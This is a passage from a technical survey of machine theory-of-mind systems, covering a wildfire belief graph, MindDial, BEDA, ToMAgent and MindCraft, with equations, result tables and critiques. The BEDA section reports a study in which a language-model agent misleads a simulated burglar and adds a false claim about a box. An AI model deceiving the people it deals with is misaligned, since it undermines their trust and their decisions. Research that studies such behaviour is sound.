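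$$h_{t,i} = p_{t-1,i}\, h^{\text{Yes}}_{t,i} + (1 - p_{t-1,i})\, h^{\text{No}}_{t,i}$$

This is how the graph remembers. The single term follows from the mixture:

$$\phi_{t,i} = \tau\big(\cos(h_{t,i}, h^{\text{Yes}}_{t,i}) - \cos(h_{t,i}, h^{\text{No}}_{t,i})\big) + w^\top \text{ReLU}(h_{t,i}) + \beta$$

The cosines measure how closely two vectors point the same way. If the resident probably held the belief before, the mixture lies nearer the "yes" embedding and the first part is positive, so beliefs tend to persist. The second part is a learned correction that lets a new observation, such as embers in the garden, raise or lower the belief. The ReLU in this part replaces negative numbers with zero.

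A similar learned formula turns an embedding of two beliefs into their pairwise term. The paper says the links between beliefs vary over time, but this formula contains neither the current observation nor the previous beliefs, so the links appear to stay the same while the single terms change from step to step.

### Learning beliefs from actions

To predict an action, the system prompts the language model, for each belief, with how likely the action is if the resident holds that belief and if they don't. It averages the two resulting embeddings, weighted by the belief's current probability. The vectors for all the beliefs then modify one another through self-attention, and a final step computes the action's probability. Self-attention is useful here because beliefs can interact in ways that a simple sum would miss. For example, a resident who fears only for the house might stay to defend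 it, but one who also fears injury might leave.

Nobody tells the system what the residents believed. Training therefore uses a second network, $q$, which guesses the beliefs in hindsight from both the observation and the action. At each step, training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(a_t \mid \mathbf{b}_t)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q(\mathbf{b}_t \mid o_t, a_t)\,\|\,p(\mathbf{b}_t \mid \mathbf{b}_{t-1}, o_t)\big)$$

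The first term is small when the guessed beliefs make the resident's actual action likely. The second measures the difference between the beliefs $q$ infers using the action and those the belief graph predicted before it. If a resident packed the car after a phone call, $q$ may infer that they feared for their home, and training then raises the probability the graph gives to that fear after such a call. For new residents, the system predicts both beliefs and actions from observations, without $q$.

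### Predicting what people did in a wildfire

The main test uses surveys of people who lived through wildfires such as the Kincade fire in California in 2019 and the Marshall fire in Colorado in 2021. The survey covers three kinds of event: a warning from an official, a warning from someone the resident knew, and the sight, sound or feel of fire nearby. For each, residents described their immediate reaction and rated from 1 to 5 how far they believed in each of six dangers:

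- damage to their home, or its destruction
- the same for their neighbourhood
- their own injury
- their own death
- injury to other people or to animals
- the death of other people or of animals

The system predicts each intermediate reaction (carry on as before, look for information, prepare and wait, or act at once) and whether the resident finally evacuated. The table's results use the language model Qwen3-8B. Macro-F1 averages performance over the possible actions, so rare ones count as much as common ones. FLARE uses a psychological theory of evacuation and learns from belief labels. Model Reconciliation has a language model explain its wrong predictions.

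| Method | Intermediate accuracy | Macro-F1 | Final accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief graph | 84.4 | 79.6 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| AutoToM | 38.6 | 18.3 | 69.6 | 52.2 |
| FLARE | 67.9 | 41.0 | 77.6 | 77.4 |
| Model Reconciliation | 24.3 | 15.2 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Language model alone | 28.0 | 16.3 | 68.9 | 40.8 |

The language model's 68.9% accuracy and 40.8 macro-F1 on the final decision are exactly what one would get by predicting the more common outcome for everyone, and AutoToM scores barely higher. Across six language models, the belief graph beat the best competing method by about 10 to 34 points on intermediate actions and by 3 to 17 points on the final decision.

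The belief graph had one advantage in this comparison, because it was trained on the actions of other residents while AutoToM and the plain language model were not. The paper doesn't compare it with an ordinary classifier trained on the same observations and actions. That test would show how much of the belief graph's lead comes from representing beliefs at all.

### Do the inferred beliefs match what people reported?

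Chen and colleagues checked the inferred beliefs against residents' own ratings, which the system never saw in training. They used Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1. With Qwen3-8B, the correlations ranged from 0.18 for "I might die" to 0.41 for damage to the neighbourhood. These are modest, though better than chance and mostly better than the baselines. Someone the system ranks high on fear for their home will quite often have reported less fear than someone it ranks low. Most residents rated their own risk of death low, which left little variation to predict. Residents also gave their ratings from memory after the fire, and may have adjusted them to fit what they did.

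The graph was better at capturing which beliefs go together. For each of the 15 pairs, the researchers measured how strongly the two ratings rose and fell together across residents, and did the same with the inferred beliefs. The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.66, which fell to 0.41 when the prompts described the resident in the third person and to 0.40 when the language model reasoned step by step.

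An experiment with $\tau$, which sets the weight of the "yes" and "no" embeddings, shows that actions alone don't determine what a node's values mean. When Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to zero, all six correlations with the survey became negative, between −0.23 and −0.34. The system had learned the beliefs in reverse, with high values for people who felt safe. It still predicted 87.0% of intermediate actions, slightly more than before, and 85.6% of final decisions. A network that predicts actions from a hidden variable works equally well whether the variable means "in danger" or "not in danger", provided it is consistent. The language model's embeddings tie each node to its proposition.

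Other ablations, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, separate the roles of the parts:

- Without the pairwise terms, the graph recovered single beliefs about as well but was worse at which beliefs go together.
- Without the dependence on the previous step, its beliefs followed people's reported changes less closely.
- Without the hindsight network, accuracy on intermediate actions fell from 84.4% to 47.9%, and the match with reported beliefs worsened too.

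Removing the pairwise terms as well as the hindsight network left accuracy at 48.0%. The links therefore help describe people's beliefs, but there is no evidence here that they help predict actions.

Chen and colleagues also reversed beliefs by hand before the system chose an action. Reversing high-confidence beliefs changed the predicted intermediate action 65% of the time, compared with 16% for beliefs with probabilities near 50%. This shows that the system uses its beliefs, as its design requires, but not whether the residents acted for the same reasons.

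### Simpler stories and larger graphs

The belief graph's advantage is smaller on SimpleToM, BigToM and OpenToM, three benchmarks of short stories with one or two beliefs and a single step. Across 15 combinations of benchmark and language model, the graph had the highest accuracy on beliefs in eight and the highest or joint highest on actions in twelve. On OpenToM, two of the five language models predicted actions better without the graph. The links between beliefs and the memory add little when a story has so few beliefs and no earlier step.

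The wildfire graph also depends on having the right propositions in advance. Its six propositions come from the survey, which follows an established theory of how people respond to disasters. Accuracy on intermediate actions fell to 61.8% with only the two beliefs about the resident's own injury and death. With four beliefs it was 83.5%, nearly as high as with six. The system can't add a node for something the survey left out, such as a belief that the road is blocked.

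More beliefs also mean more combinations. Six beliefs have 64 combinations and fifteen have 32,768, which a graphics processor can go through in about four milliseconds. Thirty would have over a billion and would require approximation. The paper's tests with ten and fifteen beliefs measured only speed.

Unlike GATA's graph, this one represents someone else's beliefs, and its probabilities can describe a resident who is wrongly convinced that the house is safe. But the system receives each resident's observations from the survey, so it doesn't have to infer who witnessed what. It also has no separate record of the facts, and the wildfire tests don't check whether it identifies a belief as false. It doesn't hold conversations, and it predicts what residents will do without advising or helping them.

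### Using inferred mental states to help

The system in *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is trained in a similar way but does act on its inferences. It is a language model that learns to propose several hypotheses about a person's mental state and give each a probability. The reward is high when the hypotheses are plausible and make the person's actions likely, and when the probabilities aren't too concentrated on one hypothesis. This is mathematically the same kind of objective as in the belief graph. After training, the model gives its hypotheses in one pass, without AutoToM's long series of calls.

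In simulated household tasks, a helper watches a person, infers their goal and fetches things they will need. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the helper sped up the work by 2.3% before MindZero's training and by 19.1% after it. Training without the reward for spreading probability across possible goals produced a gain of only 5.2%, because a helper that settles on the wrong goal too early wastes effort. Twelve human participants worked 19.7% faster with the trained helper. In these tasks, the helper tracks what people want but not their mistaken beliefs about where objects such as plates are.

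### Pedestrians who think a place is closed

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, study the problem with simulated pedestrians whose beliefs are known exactly. Each pedestrian walks to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may believe that up to five of them are closed. A neural network infers each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs from earlier walks, then uses these and the current walk so far to predict the destination. Unlike the belief graph, the network trains on the pedestrians' actual beliefs and desires, has no links between beliefs, and treats beliefs as fixed during a walk.

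Even with these labels, the network had trouble finding false beliefs. It classified 76% of its belief entries correctly, but most entries are "open", and its F1 was only 33% on places that pedestrians believed were closed. Doering and colleagues also edited the network's inputs to see how its predictions changed. Marking the pedestrian's real destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Replacing the pedestrian's preferences with those for another type of place shifted about 14 to 34 percentage points of probability towards that type. When the researchers removed the belief part, the network predicted destinations about as well as before.

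## MindDial and BEDA: choosing what to say from an estimate of the partner's beliefs

SymbolicToM, PDDL-Mind and the wildfire graph all model the beliefs of people they don't talk to. A system that takes part in a conversation also has to decide what to say next, and an estimate of its partner's beliefs is useful only if it improves that decision. Researchers have mostly tested this in games where two speakers have different information, because it is easy to count how often the speakers succeed.

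### Finding a mutual friend

*Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called MutualFriends. Two players each get a private list of 5 to 12 friends, described by three or four attributes such as school, employer and hobby. Exactly one friend is on both lists, and the players chat until both select that person. Crowdworkers played 11,157 games and succeeded in about 9,000, taking a minute and a half on average.

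Players often have to infer more from a message than its literal meaning. In one game, the first player says that most of their friends work for Google, and the second asks whether any of them went to Columbia. The question suggests that the second player has friends from Columbia, probably ones who work at Google.

He and colleagues' network, DynoNet, keeps a graph with a node for each friend on its own list and for each attribute value, such as "Columbia". If either player mentions a value that isn't on the list, the network adds a node for it. Each node also has a vector $m$ that accumulates what the players have said about it. When an utterance, represented by the vector $u$, mentions the node, the update is

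$$m_{\text{new}} = \lambda\, m_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\, u$$

where the network computes $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old vector to keep. The other nodes keep their vectors unchanged. Neighbouring nodes then exchange information, so a question about Columbia reaches the friends who went there and, in a second step, the other facts about them. A second network writes the reply, using attention to pick out relevant nodes and copying names from them where needed.

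When DynoNet played with a copy of itself, it found the friend in 96% of games, compared with 78% for a version whose graph stayed the same throughout. With human partners, DynoNet succeeded in 87% of games and the fixed-graph version in 76%, while pairs of humans succeeded in 89%. A program with hand-written rules succeeded in 88%, but its partners found it less cooperative than DynoNet. When it played with a copy of itself, it also mentioned almost twice as many names and other values as DynoNet did.

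DynoNet's graph contains the agent's own list and traces of the conversation. The vector $u$ has separate halves for the agent's utterances and the partner's, so the network can distinguish the agent's mentions of Columbia from the partner's. But no edge represents a friend on the partner's list, or the partner's opinion about who the mutual friend is. DynoNet therefore fails the first condition for first-order tracking, which requires a separate record for the target. It still plays about as well as people do, so success in this game is not by itself evidence that an agent models its partner.

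### Two estimates and the gap between them

*MindDial* (Qiu, Zhu and Zheng, 2023) adds the missing record by giving each speaker two estimates of who the mutual friend is. (Shuwen Qiu, the first author, is not the Qiu who led the work on the LIGHT agent.) For speaker A, $b_A$ is A's own belief, and $b_{BinA}$ is what A thinks B believes. The paper calls these first- and second-order beliefs, but by the convention of the celery table they are zeroth- and first-order, because A is the tracker.

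The 2023 system is a trained neural network. For each attribute, it estimates how every utterance $k$ changes the belief in each possible value, from −1 if the value drops out to 1 if it appears. It then adds up the changes:

$$b = \text{Softmax}\Big(\sum_k \Delta b_k\Big)$$

The softmax turns the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. The possible values for $b_A$ are those on A's list, and for $b_{BinA}$ they also include anything mentioned in the conversation.

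The network compares the two estimates, giving more weight to attributes on which they differ. From this comparison it computes what the paper calls the "common belief", which, despite the name, is a prediction of which values A will mention next. The network learns to make this prediction from what human players said at the same point. The part of the network that writes the reply then raises the probability of those values. A separate classifier decides whether A keeps talking, ends the turn or selects a friend.

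A later version, *MindDial* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also works with large language models. After each message, the system prompts the model for its guess at who the mutual friend is and, separately, for its guess at who its partner believes the friend is. A third prompt contains both answers and an instruction to write an utterance that will make them agree and fill in whatever is still unknown.

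### Yo-yoing, drama and Diane

The paper's example shows two friends from each player's list. A has a Diane who likes drama and prefers mornings, and another who likes tennis and prefers evenings. B has a Diane who likes yo-yoing and prefers mornings, and another who likes drama and prefers evenings. Neither of A's Dianes matches either of B's, so the mutual friend must be further down the lists.

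B asks whether either of A's friends likes yo-yoing, A says no, and B asks about a Diane who likes drama. If the network scores each change as exactly 1 or −1, the probabilities for the friend's hobby are as follows:

| Event | A's own belief: drama / tennis | A's estimate of B: drama / tennis / yo-yoing |
|---|---|---|
| B asks about yo-yoing | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.58 |
| A says no | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
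| B asks about drama and Diane | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.21 / 0.21 |

After the first question, A's record shows B leaning towards yo-yoing, although A knows that no friend on A's list does it. The record can therefore represent a false belief held by B. By the end, both estimates favour a Diane who likes drama, and her preferred time of day is unknown in both. A's most useful reply is that she prefers mornings, because B can then rule her out.

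The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the researchers labelled values as believed when a player mentioned them, but B has only asked about yo-yoing, which doesn't show a belief. The record is therefore closer to a list of the candidates B has raised. Second, after A's "no", yo-yoing has the same probability as tennis, which nobody has mentioned. With these exact scores, the record can't distinguish a hobby that A has ruled out from one that never came up. SymbolicToM has a similar limitation, since it can't record that Alice has found the basket empty.

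MindDial uses its estimate of the partner's beliefs to choose what to say, which few of the earlier systems do. Both players hear every message, so the game doesn't test whether MindDial can work out who witnessed what.

### Does the estimate of the partner help?

The 2023 paper compares versions of the system that used only one of the two estimates with the version that used both. The table gives the percentage of games in which two copies of the same agent chose the same friend, for three types of network.

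| Estimates used | Recurrent network | Transformer | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own belief | 6.6 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Estimate of the partner | 6.3 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Both | 6.9 | 10.8 | 7.7 |

Using both estimates was best each time, but it beat the better single estimate by less than one point, while results varied by up to 4.8 points between training runs. All nine versions also played far worse than DynoNet, which scored 96%, so their results are weak evidence about what helps a competent player.

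MindDial helped some large language models more than others. It raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 10.7% to 24.3%, but GPT-4's only from 75% to 76%. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on the game improved from 36.3% to 44.7% when 3% of its training dialogues included belief estimates. With 1% it reached 38.5%, and with 5% it reached 40.3%.

Qiu and colleagues also tested MindDial on CaSiNo, a negotiation between two campers over three units each of food, water and firewood. Each camper ranks the supplies differently and doesn't know the other's ranking. The model estimates the split it expects and the split its partner expects. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, again with 3% of its training dialogues annotated, the two sides' combined score rose from 28.1 to 34.7. Most of the gain came from reaching a deal more often, in 92% of negotiations instead of 70%. When the campers agreed,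 their combined score rose only slightly, from 35.8 to 36.8.

### BEDA: conditions on what to mention

A model can form an estimate and then fail to act on it. When Qiu and colleagues had ChatGPT report its beliefs during MutualFriends, it asked about one company just after reporting that the friend probably worked at another. *BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses estimated beliefs to restrict what the agent can bring up.

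BEDA starts from a list of events, which are statements about the situation that may be true or false. Let $P_A(E)$ be the probability that speaker A gives to event $E$, let $K_B E$ mean that listener B knows $E$, and let $\epsilon$ be a small tolerance. The paper defines two dialogue acts, which are things a speaker can do by saying something. For A to mention $E$ is an *adversarial* act if

$$P_A(E) \ge 1-\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P_A(\neg K_B E) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

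and an *alignment* act if

$$P_A(E) \ge 1-\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad P_A(K_B E) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

In both cases A must be nearly certain that the event is true. For an adversarial act, A must also be nearly certain that B doesn't know it, and for an alignment act, that B knows it. The agent then looks for the utterance $u$ about an event $E$ meeting these conditions that maximises $\pi_A(u \mid E, C)$, the probability of the utterance given the event and the context $C$.

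Two small classifiers built on BERT estimate these probabilities, one for whether each event is true and one for whether the partner knows it. Li and colleagues trained them on dialogues with known answers. The events that pass go to an ordinary language model, which writes the message without extra training. The list of events is supplied in advance, and the task determines the type of act. CaSiNo uses both types, combining a preference that both campers know about with one that only the speaker knows.

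The names of the acts are misleading. Suppose Bob is sure that the celery is in the box and that Alice doesn't know this. Telling her counts as adversarial, though a helpful friend would do the same. Telling her that there is a basket in the room, which she can already see, counts as alignment. An adversarial act, as defined, gives someone true information they lack, and whether that helps or harms them depends on how the speaker uses it.

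The definitions also leave out false beliefs. $\neg K_B E$ holds both for Alice, who thinks the celery is in the basket, and for someone who has never heard of the celery. From these conditions, BEDA can determine that Alice lacks a fact but not what she believes instead. The tracker that lists which true facts each person knows has the same limitation.

### Misleading a burglar

Li and colleagues tested the adversarial act in a game where a homeowner tries to trick a burglar into opening the wrong container. In one example, a Rolex is in a resin container and a pen cap is in a plastic box. The homeowner mentions noises from the resin container and says someone opened it recently, and the burglar chooses the plastic box. Both remarks are based on true events in the list. The homeowner also calls the plastic box untouched, although the burglar's friend had opened it three hours earlier. The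 conditions restrict which events the agent selects, but the language model can still add something false when it writes the message.

The researchers ran the same game with seven language models and four other methods. The average success rates were:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No belief estimate | 56.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 52.8% |
| Reviewing its own answer | 52.8% |
| Random belief estimates | 58.8% |
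| BEDA | 68.3% |

The random version is the most important comparison because it gives the model the same kind of additional information without an accurate estimate of what the burglar knows. It scored 1.9 points higher than using no estimate, and BEDA scored 9.5 points higher still. Additional reasoning lowered the average. Most of the benefit in this game therefore seems to come from knowing what the burglar knows.

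### MutualFriends with controls

The picture is less clear in MutualFriends, where BEDA uses the alignment act. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Model | No estimate | Step-by-step | Self-review | Random | MindDial | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 14.3 | 24.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 62.2 | 55.7 | 33.3 | – | 70.4 |
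| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.1 | 15.9 | – | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.7 | 62.3 | 37.7 | 41.1 | – | 64.1 |

BEDA scores 9.3 points higher on average than using no belief estimate, but about two thirds of that gain comes from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's baseline of 10.7% matches the figure in the MindDial paper, so Li and colleagues probably took it from there instead of running the game again. BEDA's lead over the best alternative for each model is smaller, about three points on average, and with Qwen2.5-7B BEDA did slightly worse than no estimate.

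MindDial's gain with GPT-3.5 looks much less impressive here, because asking the model to reason step by step, without mentioning its partner's beliefs, raised its score more than MindDial did. MindDial makes the model answer two questions before each message, so the benefit may come from the extra thinking. With GPT-4, MindDial did about as well as a baseline that used random beliefs.

Random beliefs are a poor baseline in this game because they often lower performance, cutting GPT-4o-mini's score by more than half. Comparing BEDA with that baseline would exaggerate the value of a good estimate.

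Li and colleagues compare BEDA with MindDial and conclude that estimating beliefs is not enough and that an agent needs a better way to use them. They may be right, but the two systems also estimate beliefs differently. MindDial relies on the language model's guesses, while BEDA uses a classifier that was trained on 1,000 dialogues and is right 90% of the time. The paper doesn't report a test that gives the model BEDA's estimates without any conditions, which would show how much the conditions contribute. An improvement from adding a belief estimate also doesn't prove that the estimate works as a belief, since research on the building game MindCraft suggests that such features can capture other patterns.

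BEDA's classifier was right only 74% of the time on CaSiNo, but BEDA still had the highest average reward per deal with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small LLaMA model. This average excludes negotiations that ended without a deal.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2026) similarly uses a separate probabilistic model for belief inference and leaves the dialogue to the language model. The agent plays a game where players have to work out one another's hidden roles, and it won 67% of its games against humans.

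### ToMAgent: keeping the guesses that work

BEDA needs training dialogues with known beliefs, which are hard to get outside games. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for them by selecting guesses about mental states according to how well the conversation goes afterwards. The role-play scenarios come from a collection called Sotopia. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, and one wants to keep it while the other wants to share it.

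ToMAgent is a model trained to write a guess about what it and its partner believe, want, intend, feel or know, and then a reply. To create the training data, the model writes two guesses at a given point in a conversation and two possible replies for each guess. The researchers then simulate up to four more turns with another model playing the partner, and a third model scores how far each side has achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. The researchers keep the pairs of guess and reply whose average score for the two sides is at least 9, or the best pair if none reaches that, and train the model on them.

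This procedure rewards useful guesses, whether or not they are accurate. It keeps the guess that the other camper is miserable if that guess leads to an offer to take turns with the blanket, even if the camper is warm. Hwang and colleagues say they don't aim to recover a single true mental state. The simulated partner's private goal is known, so they could have checked some of the guesses against it.

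Their comparisons help separate the effects of prompting from those of training. The table gives the average goal score on the hardest scenarios when two copies of the same agent talk to each other.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Prompted to guess mental states | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on replies only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
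| Trained on guesses only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| ToMAgent (trained on both) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Prompting alone accounts for 34% to 57% of ToMAgent's improvement, depending on the model. Training on the successful replies, without any guesses about mental states, helps by a similar amount. ToMAgent scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the models trained only on replies, so writing down mental states adds something, but it also gives the model more text to work with before it replies. No version wrote an equally long passage about something else, such as a plan for the conversation, so the experiment can't show that the benefit comes from reasoning about mental states.

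Compared with the prompted model, ToMAgent also wrote relatively more about its partner and less about itself. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of guesses about the partner rose from 72% to 78%. This increase doesn't show whether ToMAgent understands its partner better.

The gains were less reliable with other partners. When the small ToMAgent talked to an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, its own goal score was 3.95, compared with 4.35 for the version that was only prompted. The two sides' average was nearly the same in both cases, so the partner did better with ToMAgent, which is plausible for an agent trained to raise that average.

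### When belief modules get in the way

Reasoning more about others can also make an agent perform worse. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. A district's health starts at 100 and falls when supplies run low. In some runs, each agent wrote down what it expected the others to do. In others, each agent wrote down its beliefs about the city, a logic program checked them for contradictions, and the agent had up to three attempts to produce a consistent set. The researchers also tested agents with both methods and with neither.

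GPT-4o did well in every version, so the modules had little to add. GPT-3.5 improved with both. Llama-3.1-8B did best with only the predictions about others, and got worse when it also had to keep beliefs about the city. Weaker models often predicted other agents' actions wrongly and coordinated badly as a result. Kostka and Chudziak suggest that the extra work overloads these models. This fits the results, but they didn't test it separately. They also ran no formal significance tests. The agents announce their plans to one another in a shared memory, so they have less need to guess in this task.

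A language model's estimate of what its partner wants can also reflect its own interests. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate over five issues, then showed a model each transcript and asked what one of the negotiators cared about most. When the model took a negotiator's point of view, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then kept the transcript the same and changed only the interests assigned to the model. Its accuracy was 67% when these matched the interests of the negotiator it was asked about and 52% when they were reversed. A model that assumes others want what it wants will do well when the interests match, without inferring anything.

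More accurate estimates were associated with only slightly better deals. Pairs with above-median accuracy missed out on 20.0% of the value they could have shared, compared with 21.3% for the rest. On the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing, they settled on the best outcome in 27% of deals, compared with 19% for the rest. However, the model made its estimates after the negotiations ended, so they could not have influenced what the agents said.

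## MindCraft: whether modelling a partner's beliefs helps two players share a plan

MindCraft is a building game in which two players each know part of a plan. Experiments with it provide the closest look at whether belief estimates like MindDial's and BEDA's work as beliefs. One group found that features from belief models helped predict which parts a player was missing. A second group repeated the experiment and found no significant benefit.

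### Two players with part of a recipe

In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) had pairs of people make a target material together in Minecraft, a computer game set in a world of blocks. Players make new materials by hitting a block with the right tool or by stacking two blocks. Each player gets only part of the recipe and has tools that work on only some of the blocks. They see the world from their own character's viewpoint and talk by text chat.

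Every 75 seconds, the game pauses and each player answers three questions: whether one of the players has made a certain material, whether one of them knows how to make another, and what one of them is making now. The questions come in pairs, so when Bob answers whether he knows how to make blue wool, Alice answers whether she thinks he knows. The players therefore report their own beliefs, whereas in most of the datasets described so far, a researcher or a program worked out the beliefs from the events.

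The dataset contains 100 games played by 29 people, with 2,091 chat exchanges and just over 12 hours of play. An average game lasts about seven minutes and has four pauses. At every stage of the game, players agreed about 80% of the time on which materials they had made. Agreement on what the other player was making rose from about 12% at the start to over 60% at the end. Bara and colleagues treat such agreement as common ground, which uses the term more loosely than usual, because one player can be right about what the other knows without the other realising it.

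They then trained neural networks to take one player's place at each pause and predict the partner's answers. The networks received the chat and that player's video and part of the recipe. A follow-up study, *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023), added labels called dialogue moves, which describe a message's purpose, such as asking for a recipe or admitting ignorance. The table gives the best F1 scores, in percent.

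| Question about the partner | 2021 networks | With dialogue moves (2023) | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a certain material been made? | 53.6 | 59.3 | 67 |
| Does the partner know how to make it? | 49.1 | 57.6 | 58 |
| What is the partner making now? | 8.5 | 14.9 | 46 |

In 2021, the networks scored best on the first question when they used only video, which makes sense because players can often see a finished block. They matched people on the second question, though people are not very good at it, and scored far below people on the third.

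### Which edges are missing?

The 2023 study also added 60 games and a new task, collaborative plan acquisition. It represents the full plan as a graph whose nodes are materials and whose edges run from each ingredient to the material it makes. If $E$ is the set of edges in the full plan and $E_i$ the set in player $i$'s recipe, the player's missing knowledge is

$$\bar{E}_i = E \setminus E_i$$

Together, the two players have every edge. In one game, for example, lime wool and redstone make a diamond block, and iron and soul sand make redstone. Suppose Alice has the first recipe and Bob has the second.

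| Edge | Alice has it | Bob has it |
|---|---|---|
| lime wool → diamond block | yes | no |
| redstone → diamond block | yes | no |
| iron → redstone | no | yes |
| soul sand → redstone | no | yes |

To predict what Bob is missing, a model in Alice's place decides which of Alice's two edges he lacks. To predict what Alice is missing, it has to find edges it can't see. Five materials allow 20 edges from one material to another, and Alice has two of them, so the model has to find the two correct ones among the other 18.

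The network first learns to predict dialogue moves, then the partner's answers to the three questions, and finally the missing edges. In the last stage, it can also take the internal vectors of the networks from the earlier stages as input. These vectors are the "theory-of-mind features" at issue in the later dispute.

Without additional features, the network reached an F1 of 71.3% on the partner's missing edges and 17.0% on its own. The best combinations of features raised these scores to 75.0% and 21.0%, but using all the features at once gave only 73.5% and 17.4%. Bara and colleagues also found that the features made the network's predictions change less often as a game went on. They suggest that an agent should tell its partner what the partner probably lacks and ask about the gaps in its own plan.

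Oddly, the combination that scored 75.0% used features from the network that predicts what the partner is making now, the question on which networks perform worst.

### The same test with a better network

In *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) reran the 2023 network from its published code and built a second one. The 2023 network read a plan as a list, while the new one uses a graph neural network, the type of encoder GATA also uses.

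The new network also rules out edges that the game doesn't allow. For example, a material has at most two ingredients, and materials available from the start don't need a recipe. In the example, Alice already has both ingredients of the diamond block. If lime wool, iron and soul sand are available from the start, only redstone still lacks a recipe, which leaves four of the 18 candidates.

This roughly doubled the score on a player's own missing edges, from 27.7% to 57.6%. Bortoletto and colleagues credit both the graph and the rules, but the rules appear to matter more, since the graph network scored only 23.7% without them. On the partner's missing edges, the new network scored lower than the old one (56.2% against 65.4%). The large gap between the two tasks in 2023 therefore had little to do with beliefs being easier to infer than plans.

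To test the belief features, they trained each network with none of them and with each of the seven combinations of the three kinds. They also replaced the features with the players' actual answers to the questions. Every version received the dialogue moves. The table gives F1 scores, including the lowest and highest from the seven combinations.

| Network | Own edges, without | Own edges, with | Partner's edges, without | Partner's edges, with |
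|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 network, as published | 16.7 | 17.4–20.9 | 71.4 | 71.3–75.0 |
| 2023 network, run again | 27.7 | 26.1–28.4 | 65.4 | 66.3–67.2 |
| Graph network | 57.6 | 57.1–58.5 | 56.2 | 55.5–56.6 |
| 2023 network, actual answers | 26.3 | 26.6–27.0 | 60.9 | 66.0 |
| Graph network, actual answers | 58.2 | 58.2–58.6 | 51.5 | 51.0–52.2 |

Learned features made no statistically significant difference to either network in the 2024 runs. Actual answers also made little difference, except that they raised the older network's score on the partner's edges from 60.9% to 66.0%. That gain may only reflect a low starting figure, because the same network, also without belief features, scored 65.4% in the other set of runs.

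In two further checks, Bortoletto and colleagues found no correlation between how much the features helped in a game and how well the belief networks answered in it. In some games the features helped even though the belief network got every question wrong. If the features helped because they contain information about the partner's beliefs, they should have helped most where the belief networks answered well.

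The other check used a probe, like the one for GATA's graph, to predict the answers to the three questions from a network's internal vectors. The middle column below shows the results for a network trained only to find a player's own missing edges, and the last column shows the results for random numbers.

| Question | Belief features | Missing-edge network | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material made | 60.6 | 51.6 | 46.7 |
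| Partner's knowledge | 50.9 | 49.8 | 45.1 |
| Partner's current task | 10.2 | 14.1 | 9.3 |

On two of the three questions, vectors from a network not trained on beliefs were about as informative as the belief features, or more so. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the features more likely reflect "latent patterns in the data with no perceivable link to ToM". They think training a system directly on theory-of-mind questions may be the wrong approach, and suggest open-ended games in which theory of mind might emerge from interaction.

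### What counts against the conclusion

The experiment is good evidence that these features add little to this task, but weaker evidence that they contain nothing about beliefs. The probe recovered much more information about completed materials from the belief features than from the other network's vectors. The paper also mentions that a network might learn something about the partner's beliefs just from learning to find missing edges. This would make separate belief features redundant, which is a second explanation for the near-tie on the partner's knowledge.

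A bigger problem is how the task defines a correct answer. The missing edges are those absent from each player's recipe at the start, but in the 2024 study the prediction is made at the end. Suppose Alice tells Bob in the second minute how to make a diamond block. By the end he knows, but the correct answer is still that he lacks those edges, so an accurate record of what he knows by then could make the prediction worse.

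The task doesn't involve false beliefs about the plan either, because a recipe can lack an edge but never has a wrong one. A model only has to track what a player doesn't know, as with the list of known facts that failed the celery test. The players' answers also leave much of a typical plan uncovered, since an average game has four pauses and players are asked about their partner's knowledge of a single material at each one.

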